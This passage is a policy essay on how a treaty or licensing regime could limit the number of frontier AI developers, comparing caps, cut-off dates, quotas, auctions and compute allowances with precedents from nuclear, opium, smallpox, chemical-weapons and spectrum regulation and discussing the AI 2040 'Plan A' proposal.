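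Licences could also expire after a few years, with anyone free to compete for the next term. Expiry gives a licensee a reason to behave well, but it may discourage investment. A data centre that cost $10 billion and earned $3 billion a year would need more than three years to pay for itself, so a company with a two-year licence might not build it unless its successor had to buy it. If the regulator favoured the most capable applicant at renewal, licensees would race one another near the end of each term. Judging applicants on safety and compliance would avoid this, but newcomers could show only how they had handled smaller models, since the regime would have forbidden them to train larger ones.

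Reserving a place for a newcomer addresses that problem more directly. When Orange merged with MásMóvil in Spain in 2024, the European Commission required the merged company to transfer spectrum to Digi, until then a virtual operator, so that Spain kept four competitors. Several regulators have also let new networks charge rivals higher fees for connecting calls than established networks could, probably to help the new networks grow.

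In France, Free launched as the fourth mobile network in January 2012, with cheap, contract-free plans. The three established networks had introduced their own contract-free brands shortly before, and they cut those brands' prices once Free arrived. Genakos and colleagues describe early evidence suggesting that the main brands' prices hardly changed and that customers gained mostly through Free and the new brands. The timing of the new brands suggests that the prospect of a competitor had some effect even before Free launched.

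A reserved AI licence would need to come with access to computing power, the equivalent of Digi's spectrum, because a newcomer with permission to train but no chips could not compete. The regime might have to require the largest licensees to rent it out to the newcomer at a regulated price. The newcomer would also have to meet the same security and safety standards as everyone else, and the licence might go unused for years while nobody qualified. Established licensees would have an incentive to argue that no applicant met the standards, so a body that they neither fund nor advise should decide who qualifies.

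## Treaties that fix the number of permitted holders

Reserving a place for a newcomer makes sense only if places are limited, and the firmest way to limit them is to write the limit into the treaty. States have never done this for AI, but they have done something like it for nuclear weapons, opium exports, smallpox virus and the most dangerous chemical weapons, with widely varying results.

### What a fixed number changes

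A fixed number makes some breaches obvious. If a treaty permits five named licensees and a sixth organisation starts a frontier training run, nobody has to judge its safety work to establish a breach. If the treaty set entry criteria instead, the organisation's government could argue for months that it qualified. A treaty with a fixed number would still need to define what counts as one developer.

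A fixed limit also prevents the number of licensed developers from growing gradually. Each new licence adds only a little to the chance of a disaster, so a regulator might find good reasons to approve five applicants in a row. But if the new licensees are as risky as the existing ones, going from five to ten nearly doubles that chance. A fixed limit also tells governments more about what they are agreeing to. If a treaty allots three places to American developers and two to Chinese ones, both governments know the balance before they sign, whereas under open criteria the balance depends on who applies later.

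The main drawback is that governments would compete for places. In Mankiw and Whinston's example, a cap of five would give each licensee a profit of 0.78, compared with none under free entry. Governments would want that profit, and the influence that comes with it, for their own developers. Governments that could undermine the treaty, because their countries make essential equipment or could build frontier AI outside it, can demand a place in return for joining. If two great powers want two licences each, and three states that supply chips or chipmaking machines insist on one each, the treaty starts with seven licensees instead of four, for reasons unrelated to safety.

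Fixing the number in a treaty also commits governments to a judgement that negotiators made with early information. The negotiators could be wrong about how many developers are safe or which ones deserve a place. Correcting the mistake requires consent, often from governments that benefit from it. If five governments must all approve a sensible change, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of approving it, the change has only about a one-in-three chance of passing. The same difficulty also makes it harder for lobbyists to change a well-chosen number.

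### Nuclear weapons: a cut-off date

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 limits nuclear-weapon states to five through a cutoff date rather than a stated number. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China had done so. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts international inspection. The treaty doesn't limit how many weapons the five may have.

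The cut-off date had already passed when negotiators presented a draft on 24 August 1967 (discussed in an American memorandum in the National Security Archive), so no state could qualify by rushing to test a bomb. An AI treaty that promised a licence to everyone who trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of next year would make developers rush to qualify. Setting the date in the past avoids this, though it still rewards developers who rushed before then.

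In return for forgoing the bomb, the other states were promised a share in peaceful nuclear technology and good-faith negotiations among all parties, with no deadline, to end the arms race and disarm. Dombey's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* quotes France's complaint that the draft "sanctions the supremacy of some countries" over the rest. France was one of the five permitted nuclear powers, but it did not join until 1992.

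The treaty is very hard to change. An amendment needs a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every member of the IAEA's governing board, and it binds only the states that ratify it. As Dombey notes, the parties have never amended it. In 1995, 25 years after the treaty took effect, they had their one scheduled chance to let it lapse, and they extended it indefinitely.

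The treaty has recognized only five nuclear-weapon states for more than half a century, but nine countries now have nuclear weapons. NTI's *The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2024), a fact sheet from an American non-profit, lists the four outside the treaty as India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. North Korea withdrew in 2003 and is the only party to have done so. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so they did not violate it. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*, the treaty's 1967 cutoff means they could join only as states without nuclear weapons. After India and Pakistan tested bombs in 1998, the UN Security Council declared that neither could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state.

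Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people once expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty helped keep the number down, but so did the cost and difficulty of building a bomb, and alliances that protected countries without one.

### Opium: seven named exporters

The Opium Protocol of 1953 allowed parties to import opium from only seven countries, and only if the exporting country had joined the Protocol. The text in *United Nations Opium Conference* (1953), published by the UN's drugs office (UNODC), lists Bulgaria, Greece, India, Iran, Turkey, the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body, had proposed limiting exports to countries that had exported opium in 1950.

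A listed country that gave up exporting could never return to the list, so the number of exporters could fall but not rise. A country that wanted to stop for only a few years had a reason to stay on the list. A similar rule for AI would discourage a licensee from giving up its licence during a long pause.

The delegates seem to have been uneasy about the restrictions they were creating. They urged governments to prevent price-fixing and market-sharing in the opium trade, and declared that the restrictions should not become a precedent for other trade. They also disagreed about what the Protocol would achieve. In one resolution, they described limiting the number of exporters as necessary to limit production, but in the United Nations record of the conference, a delegate warns against letting the public believe that the Protocol really limited production. The Protocol capped the stocks each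 country could hold at the end of the year but set no direct limit on the harvest. Similarly, a cap on AI licensees would not limit total training compute unless the treaty also capped compute.

The Protocol could take effect only after 25 states had ratified it, including three of the seven exporters and three of nine countries that manufactured drugs. Any five exporters could therefore block it by staying out. India ratified it in 1954 and Iran in 1959, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection, but the third exporter, Greece, did not ratify it until February 1963. The Protocol took effect the following month, almost ten years after the conference adopted it.

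By then governments had agreed on a looser rule. In 1961 they met to combine the existing drug treaties into one, using a draft that kept the closed list of seven. Boister explains in *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* that opponents argued the list violated the equality of sovereign states. The Soviet bloc opposed closed lists even though the Soviet Union and Bulgaria had places on this one. UNODC (1962) describes a clash between limiting the number of producers and letting every country, especially poorer ones, use its natural resources freely.

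Under the compromise, any country that had exported opium in the ten years before 1961 could continue. A newcomer exporting more than five tons a year needed approval from the UN's Economic and Social Council, while a smaller one only had to notify the drug control board. The new convention took effect on 13 December 1964, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961*. For states that joined, it replaced the Protocol, whose closed list had been in force for 21 months.

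The industry later moved away from opium, the product the list covered. Most legal morphine now comes from poppy straw, the dried plant, which manufacturers can process without first collecting opium. The Protocol required governments to supervise the use of straw but did not restrict which countries could export it. Australia, which was not one of the seven listed countries, became a leading grower. A list of frontier developers could similarly become less effective if other organisations reached the same capabilities with training runs below the threshold.

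### Smallpox: two laboratories

The limit on smallpox virus came from resolutions of the World Health Assembly, in which the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) vote, not from a treaty. As the disease was disappearing, WHO wrote to governments and to the directors of 823 laboratories to find out who had the virus. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter of the official history of eradication, reports that 75 laboratories had it in 1975 and that some others had forgotten about their samples. By July 1977, 57 laboratories had agreed to destroy or transfer their stocks.

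| End of year | Laboratories with known stocks |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 18 |
| 1978 | 13 |
| 1979 | 7 |
| 1980 | 6 |
| 1981 | 4 |
| 1982 | 3 |
| 1983 | 2 |

An accident in 1978 sped up the fall in the number of laboratories holding smallpox virus. Ten months after the last natural case, two people in Birmingham, England, caught smallpox in an outbreak linked to a laboratory. One of them died, and the laboratory's director killed himself. By the end of 1979, five of the eight European laboratories that still had the virus had disposed of it. That December an expert commission recommended a maximum of four laboratories worldwide, and the World Health Assembly accepted this in 1980. The number soon fell below four, because the remaining laboratories had less and less reason to keep the virus. South Africa kept its stock until scientists had copied the virus's genes in fragments that they could study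 without live virus.

The last two collections of variola virus, which causes smallpox, were in Atlanta and Moscow. Russia moved its collection to VECTOR, a research centre in Siberia, in 1994, but the total stayed at two. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999), no other laboratory could hold copies of more than 20 per cent of the virus's genetic material at any one time. Without that rule, a laboratory could have evaded the limit by holding the virus's genetic material instead of the virus itself.

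As far as anyone knows, the limit of two has held for more than 40 years, but attempts to reduce it to zero have failed. WHO's expert committee recommended destroying the virus in June 1996, but the World Health Assembly postponed the destruction to June 1999. In the Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002), governments authorised further "temporary" retention. They again endorsed keeping the virus in 2024 and plan another review by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. WHO still inspects the sites every two years, and its inspectors found nothing that needed immediate correction when they visited Atlanta in spring 2026.

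Fear of hidden stocks is one reason the number has not reached zero. In 1995 advisers to the American government supported destroying the virus eventually, but wanted to wait for more research on drugs and vaccines in case somebody used an unregistered stock as a weapon. Forgotten samples had already turned up in California and Tanzania in 1979. Governments that hoped to reduce the number of frontier developers from five to zero might stall for the same reason, since licensees would want to keep working as long as they suspected a secret project.

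### Chemical weapons: one main facility per state

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, limits how many facilities in each state may make Schedule 1 chemicals, which are nerve agents and other highly dangerous chemicals with few peaceful uses. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows a state to make them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks, and normally only at a "single small-scale facility".

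The Convention also limits the size of that facility. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and a state may have no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals at any time. A state must declare a new facility at least 180 days before it starts work and must accept inspections and monitoring instruments.

The single-facility rule has several exceptions. A state may also make up to 10 kilograms a year at one other site for protective purposes, and the same amount at each of any number of sites for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for these civilian purposes do not have to declare their production. A country with one main facility and twenty small medical sites could therefore comply. A treaty on AI could similarly give each state one licence for the largest training runs and allow any number of smaller runs, with lighter checks.

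The quota applies to each member state and does not limit the worldwide total. The Convention has 193 members, so it would permit 193 main facilities, but the actual number is much smaller because few states want one.

The Convention's members have updated the list of chemicals without changing the quota. The *Declarations Handbook* (2022) from the OPCW, the Convention's inspection body, reports that in 2019 members added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1, the first change to the lists since the Convention took effect. The change followed the 2018 poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent that was not then on the list. OPCW (2020) explains that the existing rules on facilities apply to the new chemicals. The single-facility rule has survived, but it could not prevent an attack with an agent that nobody had declared. AI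 could also change too fast for a treaty that, like the Convention, took 22 years to make its first update.

### A list, a date, a total or a quota

The four limits differ in who can enter later and in how the number changes.

| Kind of limit | Precedent | Can a new holder enter? | What happens to the number over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named list | Seven opium exporters | Only if the parties revise the list | Falls when a country gives up its place |
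| Cut-off date | Five nuclear-weapon states | No, without an amendment | Stays the same or falls |
| Global total | Two smallpox laboratories | Only by replacing a holder | Stays the same until the Assembly changes it |
| Quota per state | One main chemical facility each | Yes, if its state has not used the quota | Rises as more states use their quota |

Naming AI companies would leave the least doubt about who has a licence, but companies merge, fail and split much more often than countries do. A list of states would last longer, although each state would still have to choose its licensees. A cut-off date would admit every developer that had met the threshold by that day. Negotiators would need an accurate count of past training runs before choosing the date, or they might expect five licensees and get twelve.

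A global total allows a better developer to replace a worse one, but somebody has to decide which is better. A quota per state avoids that decision and treats states equally, which would answer the objection that defeated the opium list. However, the quota would be a weak limit if many states used it. If twenty states each licensed one developer, and each developer had a 2 per cent annual risk of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be 33 per cent.

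### Limits on things that few people want

The smallpox limit lasted partly because it applied to a shrinking activity. After smallpox was eradicated, most laboratories lost little by giving up the virus. Demand for Schedule 1 chemicals is also small and fairly steady. The NPT restricts nuclear weapons, which have no lawful market, and leaves nuclear power open to every party.

Of the four, only opium had a large lawful trade, and its limit lasted the shortest time. This is only one case, and governments also disliked other parts of the Protocol, such as the power of an international board to impose an embargo. But the objection from countries left off the list would apply at least as strongly to frontier AI, which is worth far more than opium was. Compensating those countries as the NPT does would also be harder, because the commercial product and the dangerous one can come from the same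 training run.

Rapid growth makes a fixed limit harder to enforce. If the gain from breaking the limit is 1 today and triples every year, while the expected penalty stays at 10, breaking it becomes profitable after a little over two years. More organisations would probably become able to break it too, as better chips and algorithms made frontier training easier. By contrast, fewer laboratories had a use for smallpox virus each year.

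### A sixth developer under a cap of five

Suppose a treaty permits five equally strong licensees, three American and two Chinese, and a company in a country that never joined then trains a model as capable as theirs. That country has not violated the treaty, just as India did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had never joined, when it tested a nuclear bomb. The members could admit the company, pay it to stop, merge it with a licensee or try to exclude it.

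Admitting the company would bring its model under inspection, but it would also show other outsiders that they can get a licence by reaching the frontier without one. Suppose a secret project costs $20 billion, has a 40 per cent chance of success, and would earn a licence worth $60 billion if it succeeded and was admitted. If the project's backers expect members to admit one successful outsider in five, the chance of a licence is worth $4.8 billion to them. If the sixth developer's admission leads them to expect nine in ten, it is worth $21.6 billion, and a seventh project becomes profitable. An entry fee of $30 billion would reduce that to $10.8 billion. Admission also reopens bargaining over the number of places, because China might demand another to balance a sixth licensee allied with the United States.

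The five licensees could keep their number at five by buying out a sixth firm, and both sides could profit. In Mankiw and Whinston's example, competition from the sixth firm would reduce the licensees' combined profit by 2.4. The newcomer has already paid its set-up cost of 1 and would earn 1.3 from sales, so it would accept any price above 1.3. But another company could then spend 1 to set up and expect to sell out for at least 1.3. Three buy-outs at the lowest acceptable price would cost 3.9, which is the licensees' entire combined profit.

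Members would also find it hard to confirm that a developer had stopped. They could collect its chips and delete its weights, but its researchers would remember how they built the model. The developer's government would need to trust the members as well. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory in return for compensation and assurances about its borders from the United States, Britain and Russia. Russia broke its assurance in 2014, which makes a similar bargain less attractive to any government thinking of giving up a powerful technology.

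A merger would keep the company's researchers at work and put them under inspection, and the treaty would still have five licensees, but one would be twice as large as each of the others. If that licensee were American, the American share of frontier capability would rise from 60 to 67 per cent, and China would probably see this as a way around the treaty. A joint American and Chinese purchase would be fairer but much harder to manage. Outsiders would still learn that a company that reaches the frontier can sell for a good price, so a merger would encourage new projects in much the same way as a buy-out. If the two teams kept separate leaders who decided separately what to train, there would in practice still be six frontier developers.

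Exclusion does the least damage to the rule, but leaves the most capable unlicensed developer without inspectors. Exclusion can also weaken over time. The United States sanctioned India after its 1998 nuclear tests, yet in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control nuclear exports, allowed India to buy civilian nuclear technology without joining the NPT. India had become too important to isolate, and the same might be true of a country with a frontier AI developer.

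Members could put more pressure on an AI developer than on a nuclear power, because a developer that cannot buy chips falls behind if its rivals keep growing, while a country can keep a bomb for decades without new supplies from abroad. If licensees increased their training compute fourfold a year, they would be using 16 times as much as the excluded developer after two years. But if the treaty also slowed the licensees, the excluded developer would stay close to them for much longer, and better algorithms might let it take the lead. A regime that combines a cap with a slowdown therefore depends more on stopping a sixth developer before it reaches the frontier. Members also could not recall a developer's published weights by excluding it.

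The best response to a sixth developer probably depends on whether it already has a working frontier model. If it doesn't, members can protect the cap by denying it chips, with few drawbacks. Once it does, getting inspectors inside probably matters more than keeping the number at five, and members might do best to admit the developer on terms that leave it worse off than if it had never built the model. They would find it easier to agree on those terms when they signed the treaty, before anyone knew which country's developer would have to accept them.

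## Letting entry criteria set the number

If members can agree in advance on terms for admitting a sixth developer, they could offer the same terms to everyone and leave the number of developers out of the treaty. Any organisation that met the entry criteria would get a licence. Negotiators would still influence the number through the criteria they chose, but they might not know how many organisations would qualify.

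### From a compute threshold to a number of developers

The compute threshold determines how many organisations could apply. If it stays fixed while computing gets cheaper, that number grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses a forecast in which AI chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. If chip prices stayed the same, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $22 million in three years. If five organisations can afford the run today, and halving its cost doubles the number that can, about 22 could afford it after three years.

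Better algorithms also add to the pressure. They make the model from a 10²⁶ FLOP run more capable, so more organisations will think the run is worth its price, even though better algorithms don't make it cheaper.

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of publicly released models above two fixed thresholds and one that moves with the largest training run.

| Threshold | Models by April 2025 | Forecast | 90 per cent range |
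|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| A tenth of the largest run so far | Not given | 14 to 16 new models a year | 6 to 35 |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2030 are 61 and 528. These projections rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so they could miss lesser-known ones.

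A developer can train many models, so the number of licensees would be much smaller than the number of models. An Epoch AI survey that ends in mid-2025 lists 33 models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Only 12 developers made these models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33. One of the 12, Inflection AI, had already stopped developing frontier models after Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024.

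At that ratio of 2.75 models per developer, Kumar and Manning's 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP would come from about 29 developers, with a range from 16 to 54. The true number will probably be lower, because established developers keep adding models to the total. Even so, a treaty that licensed every developer above 10²⁶ FLOP could easily have more than a dozen licensees by 2029.

The number also depends on how concentrated spending is. Kumar and Manning point out that if the largest training run uses half of a year's training compute, at most two developers can train at that scale, but if it uses 5 per cent, up to 20 can. They expected more developers to reach the largest scale, but in Epoch AI's low scenario only one or two developers still pay for the largest runs.

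A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would keep the number of developers steadier, but it would let dangerous models out of the regime. In Epoch AI's central scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. A run as large as today's largest would then fall below the threshold in about 18 months, and anyone could repeat it without a licence. If the treaty froze the size of the largest run, the threshold would stop rising too, and the number of developers above it would grow as computing became cheaper.

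### Conditions that shorten the list

The treaty could restrict licences to developers that have strong security, evidence of safe development and the means to pay for any harm they cause, as well as the money for a training run.

A strict security rule could sharply reduce the number of licensees. Hadshar informally estimated that the US government could bring two to five American projects to a high level of security. A liability rule would affect companies much more than states. If each licensee had to post a $20 billion bond, Google could probably manage it and most start-ups could not, while a state laboratory would have its government's backing. A bond could not compensate for a catastrophe, but it would give owners a reason to prevent smaller accidents.

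It is hard to predict how many applicants would meet several conditions at once. Imagine that 24 organisations can afford the training run. Twelve of them can meet the security rule, 16 the safety rule and 12 the liability rule. If passing one test had no bearing on passing another, four would pass all three. But rich, well-run organisations tend to do well on every test, and if the same 12 passed all three, there would be 12 licensees.

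Conditions also discourage applicants by raising costs. In Mankiw and Whinston's example, compliance costs of 2 per firm would cut the number of firms from seven to three, as would a licence fee of 2. The fee would go to the public, whereas the three firms would spend a combined 6 on guards, tests and secure hardware. That spending is worthwhile if it buys at least 6 worth of safety, but it would be an expensive way to only limit the number of firms.

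Negotiators who want five licensees can write criteria that only five developers meet, without mentioning the number. They can do this by ranking the likely applicants and setting the requirement between the fifth and the sixth. If the fifth-largest developer has 400,000 advanced chips and the sixth has 250,000, a minimum of 300,000 admits only the top five. Because the rule appears neutral, excluded governments may accept it more easily than a list of names.

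The number would hold only until the sixth developer bought another 50,000 chips, which the rule would encourage it to do. A security requirement would be a better choice, because an organisation that worked to meet it would at least become harder to steal from. If negotiators kept raising the requirement whenever a developer was about to qualify, the treaty would in practice cap the number of developers, and those excluded would have little reason to trust the criteria.

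### Plan A's rule on who may develop

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is the fullest proposal for a regime without a cap on the number of developers. It presents its recommendation as a story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) until 2040. Both countries hold their developers to the same ceiling on capability and raise it together. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training models and selling access to them, as *Introducing Plan A* explains, but in data centres that both governments monitor. Each government regulates its own companies.

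Nearly all AI research would be public. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes the plan as letting anyone see roughly what an AI company's own researchers see and run the same experiments. Model weights and customers' data would stay secret.

The ceiling and the published research are meant to let other developers catch up. Suppose the leader is at the ceiling with a capability of 100, and a rival is at 80 and gaining 10 a year. If the ceiling stays at 100, the rival reaches it in two years, or in one if the leader's published methods double the rival's speed. Without a ceiling, the leader could use those two years to move further ahead.

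Axios' *First look* (2026) describes spreading power across more companies and countries as one of the plan's main methods. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, says in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that he wants to avoid a few chief executives, or one president, controlling all the most capable AI. In the scenario, AI becomes a commodity by the mid-2030s, with many similar products competing for customers. Publishing how developers train their models would also make it harder to give a model a secret loyalty.

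Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, predicts that public research would make rules much easier to enforce. When METR assessed several companies' risks, it had to justify each question in advance, and the companies could redact their answers. Under Plan A, outsiders could examine the research themselves, and the best-qualified of them would work for rival developers. Licensing more developers would therefore add some inspectors.

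Nobody has worked out how many developers Plan A would produce. The AI Futures Project says it would still like to model the number of companies at the frontier. The number could be large, because newcomers would not have to repeat the leaders' research. For 15 licensees to be as safe as five, the ceiling and public scrutiny would have to cut each licensee's risk of causing a disaster by about two-thirds.

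Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance that governments adopt the plan, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if governments did adopt it, Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to Russian roulette. He recommends the plan because he considers every alternative worse.

### Does public research spread dangerous methods?

The most important objection for licensing is that published methods would help organisations outside the regime as well as inside it. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader argued that researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict such knowledge to researchers with security clearance. Another worried that people could use new techniques to make existing open models dangerous. Requiring a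 licence to train above a compute threshold would not prevent either outcome.

Plan A accepts that secrecy would keep more algorithmic progress from spreading. Its rough guess is that 67 per cent would leak under its proposal, against 14 per cent if researchers had to live and work inside sealed data centres. It still favours openness because it considers bad regulation a bigger concern than secret projects, and it argues that outsiders need the evidence to judge whether a model is safe. It also relies on regulators in both countries to ban dangerous lines of research before anyone has results to publish.

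How well entry criteria work depends partly on how far better algorithms can replace chips. A reader who defended the plan on this point estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If that is right, published methods would mostly help organisations with big data centres, which inspectors can find. But if a method worked on a few hundred chips, no entry criteria could control who used it. The regime could reduce this danger by publishing less about methods that work at small scale, though somebody would have to recognise them before they were published.

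The plan's openness is also meant to reduce racing, as it does in Gan's model. Some readers replied that being first is still valuable, and that the chance to publish attracts good researchers. According to one of them, a co-author of the plan has since agreed that slowing algorithmic progress must depend mostly on regulation.

A larger number of developers would make that regulation harder. A reader imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training method, which its lenient national regulator had approved. By the time the American regulator, with a staff of 200 and many other complaints to handle, had raised the matter with India, European and American companies had copied the method. The reader doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold through such regulation. This hypothetical shows a real drawback of letting frontier development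 spread to countries whose regulators differ. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that in the scenario, the two countries' leaders settle a similar dispute, over a Chinese company's discovery, through bargaining and threats.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes two other objections from Krier, who once worked for the British government. He thinks the plan would give governments the tools for repression, and that the worst abuses of power have usually come from states, not companies. The paper replies that an American president can already commandeer a company or block its exports, and that the plan would let the public and foreign governments see what the US government can already see. This is a fair answer about secrecy, but a government that abuses its power openly would still have the tools for repression.

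Krier objects on economic grounds that a ceiling is a poor way to spread technology, much as rent control is a poor way to increase the supply of housing. He would encourage companies to build and adopt AI products instead. A ceiling does stop leaders from pulling away, but somebody still has to fund the followers, and the authors agree that their plan would greatly reduce AI companies' profits. Planned Obsolescence likewise predicts that full openness would wipe out very valuable intellectual property and much of America's lead over China. The companies and the government that would have to accept the plan first therefore have the most to lose from it.

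### When bidders decide how many

Governments have occasionally let an auction determine the number of licences. In the summer of 2000, seven companies took part in Germany's auction of radio spectrum for third-generation mobile networks. The spectrum was split into twelve equal blocks and each winner had to buy two or three, so the auction could produce four to six licences.

After one of the seven bidders dropped out, the other six could have had two blocks each. But the two largest networks, T-Mobile and Mannesmann, kept bidding for a third block. If both had succeeded, there would have been room for only five licences. They eventually gave up, and all six companies got two blocks each. The extra rounds had added tens of billions of marks to the total price, which reached about €50 billion.

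Two of the six winners never built a lasting business. MobilCom ran out of money for its network and returned its licence in 2003. Quam, owned by Telefónica and Sonera, stopped operating in 2002, and the regulator revoked its licence in 2004 because Quam had not built the required network. Germany was left with the four networks it had before the auction.

Britain had fixed the number at five for its auction that spring and reserved one licence for a newcomer. Thirteen companies bid, and all five winners launched networks, including the newcomer, which became Three. The British winners paid slightly more per inhabitant than the German ones, so high prices alone don't explain why two German licences failed. Germany had two newcomers trying to join four established networks, while Britain had one. A comparison of two auctions is weak evidence, but the German bidders clearly misjudged how many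 networks would survive.

*Designing a Private Industry* (Dana and Spier, 1994) studies a government that doesn't know firms' costs and uses an auction to decide both who gets a licence and how many to issue. Bids can reveal which firms are efficient, but they measure profits, and firms earn more when they have fewer rivals. In Mankiw and Whinston's example, a monopolist earns more than three firms combined, so a government that sought only to raise the most money would sell one licence. Three firms are better than one once the government adds buyers' gains to the profits.

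Germany's rules did not make that adjustment, and a bidder could exclude a rival by paying enough. The auction may still have ended with six licences partly because a network that paid to keep out a competitor would have shared the benefit with all the others, so each had good reason to let another network pay.

An auction of AI licences would need a further adjustment for the danger each extra licensee creates, which bids do not reveal. A reckless developer might even bid more than a careful one because it expects to reach the market sooner. The regime could avoid this by limiting the auction to applicants that already met its safety and security criteria. It would also need to monitor winners' debts, since a licensee that had borrowed heavily for its licence would be under pressure to launch products early.

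### Ceilings, minimums and reviews

A treaty can combine criteria with limits on the result. The designs differ most when a licensee fails or a new developer qualifies.

| Design | A licensee fails | A new developer qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria with a ceiling of six | The next qualified applicant takes its place, or the number falls | It gets a licence if there is room and otherwise waits |
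| Criteria with a minimum of three | If only two remain, members must help another to qualify | It gets a licence |
| A number that members review every two years | The place stays empty until the review, unless the rules allow a replacement | It waits for the review |
| Criteria with a fixed total of compute | Its share of compute becomes available to others | It gets a licence but must obtain a share of compute |

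A ceiling protects against too many applicants, such as the dozens of developers that could pass 10²⁶ FLOP by 2029, but it makes qualified newcomers wait for a place. If each of six licensees has a 5 per cent chance of leaving in a given year, a place opens in about one year out of four. A newcomer might have to keep its researchers and chips idle for years, and would probably sell itself to a licensee instead. If the next place goes to the first developer to qualify, developers will race to qualify, whereas ranking applicants by their safety record would reward care.

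A minimum is useful only if members must act when the number falls below it. They could pay for a newcomer's security, rent it chips or split up a large licensee. Without such a duty, nobody may step in, as happened when Germany's number fell from six to four. A minimum could also make a regulator reluctant to suspend one of the last three licensees, however badly it behaved. The treaty should therefore let the number fall below the minimum temporarily and forbid members to lower the safety standard to restore the number.

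Reviews let members correct a number that turns out to be wrong, but they need to be frequent. Kumar and Manning's central forecast is that the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP will rise from 2 to 81 in less than four years, so a treaty with a five-year review could miss the whole change.

If members can't agree, a single government could remove a ceiling that lapses without unanimous renewal, or preserve a bad one that continues until every government agrees to change it. Under simple majority voting, five governments that each had an independent 80 per cent chance of supporting a sensible change would pass it 94 per cent of the time. The treaty could limit each change to one licence up or down so that outvoted governments had less to fear.

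### Limiting compute instead of developers

Members could leave the number of licensees open but fix the total compute that licensees may use for frontier training. Each licensee would hold an allowance and could sell what it didn't need. A new developer would buy its allowance from the others, so the same amount of training would be divided among more organisations. The fixed total would limit the risk from training runs, but not the risk from theft or careless staff.

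Some of Plan A's critics also prefer limits on compute because developers could use the plan's growing stock of chips to race if the agreement collapsed. Forethought's Tom Davidson calls these chips "dry tinder". The AI Futures Project thinks a version that limits compute instead of algorithms is worth exploring and would be easier to enforce. It estimates that cutting research compute to a tenth would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80 per cent range from 3.5 to 8. The original plan already includes tradable permits for computing power, which countries use to hold economic growth to one doubling a year.

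A limit on total compute can encourage mergers. If the yearly total is 10²⁷ FLOP, ten equal licensees can each do a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If they merged into two, each of those could do a run five times as large and probably train a more capable model than any of the ten could. Members would therefore also need a limit on the size of a single run.

Limiting each licensee's share of the compute could keep control spread out. If no licensee may hold more than 30 per cent, at least four are needed to use all of it, and their effective number can't fall below about 3.6. If a licensee failed, the others could buy its allowance only until they reached the 30 per cent limit. The regulator could offer the rest to newcomers or leave it unused, though leaving it unused would slow frontier training until another developer qualified.

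The total would also have to change as algorithms improved. If a given amount of compute could do three times as much each year, members would have to cut the total by two-thirds a year just to keep capabilities from rising. Licensees would resist those cuts, and so would governments that had recently paid for data centres.

Established licensees could also refuse to sell to a newcomer. Allowances that expire would prevent this. If each lasted five years and a fifth of them came up for sale every year, a new developer could always bid for some of them, and the regulator could reduce the total by offering fewer allowances than had expired.
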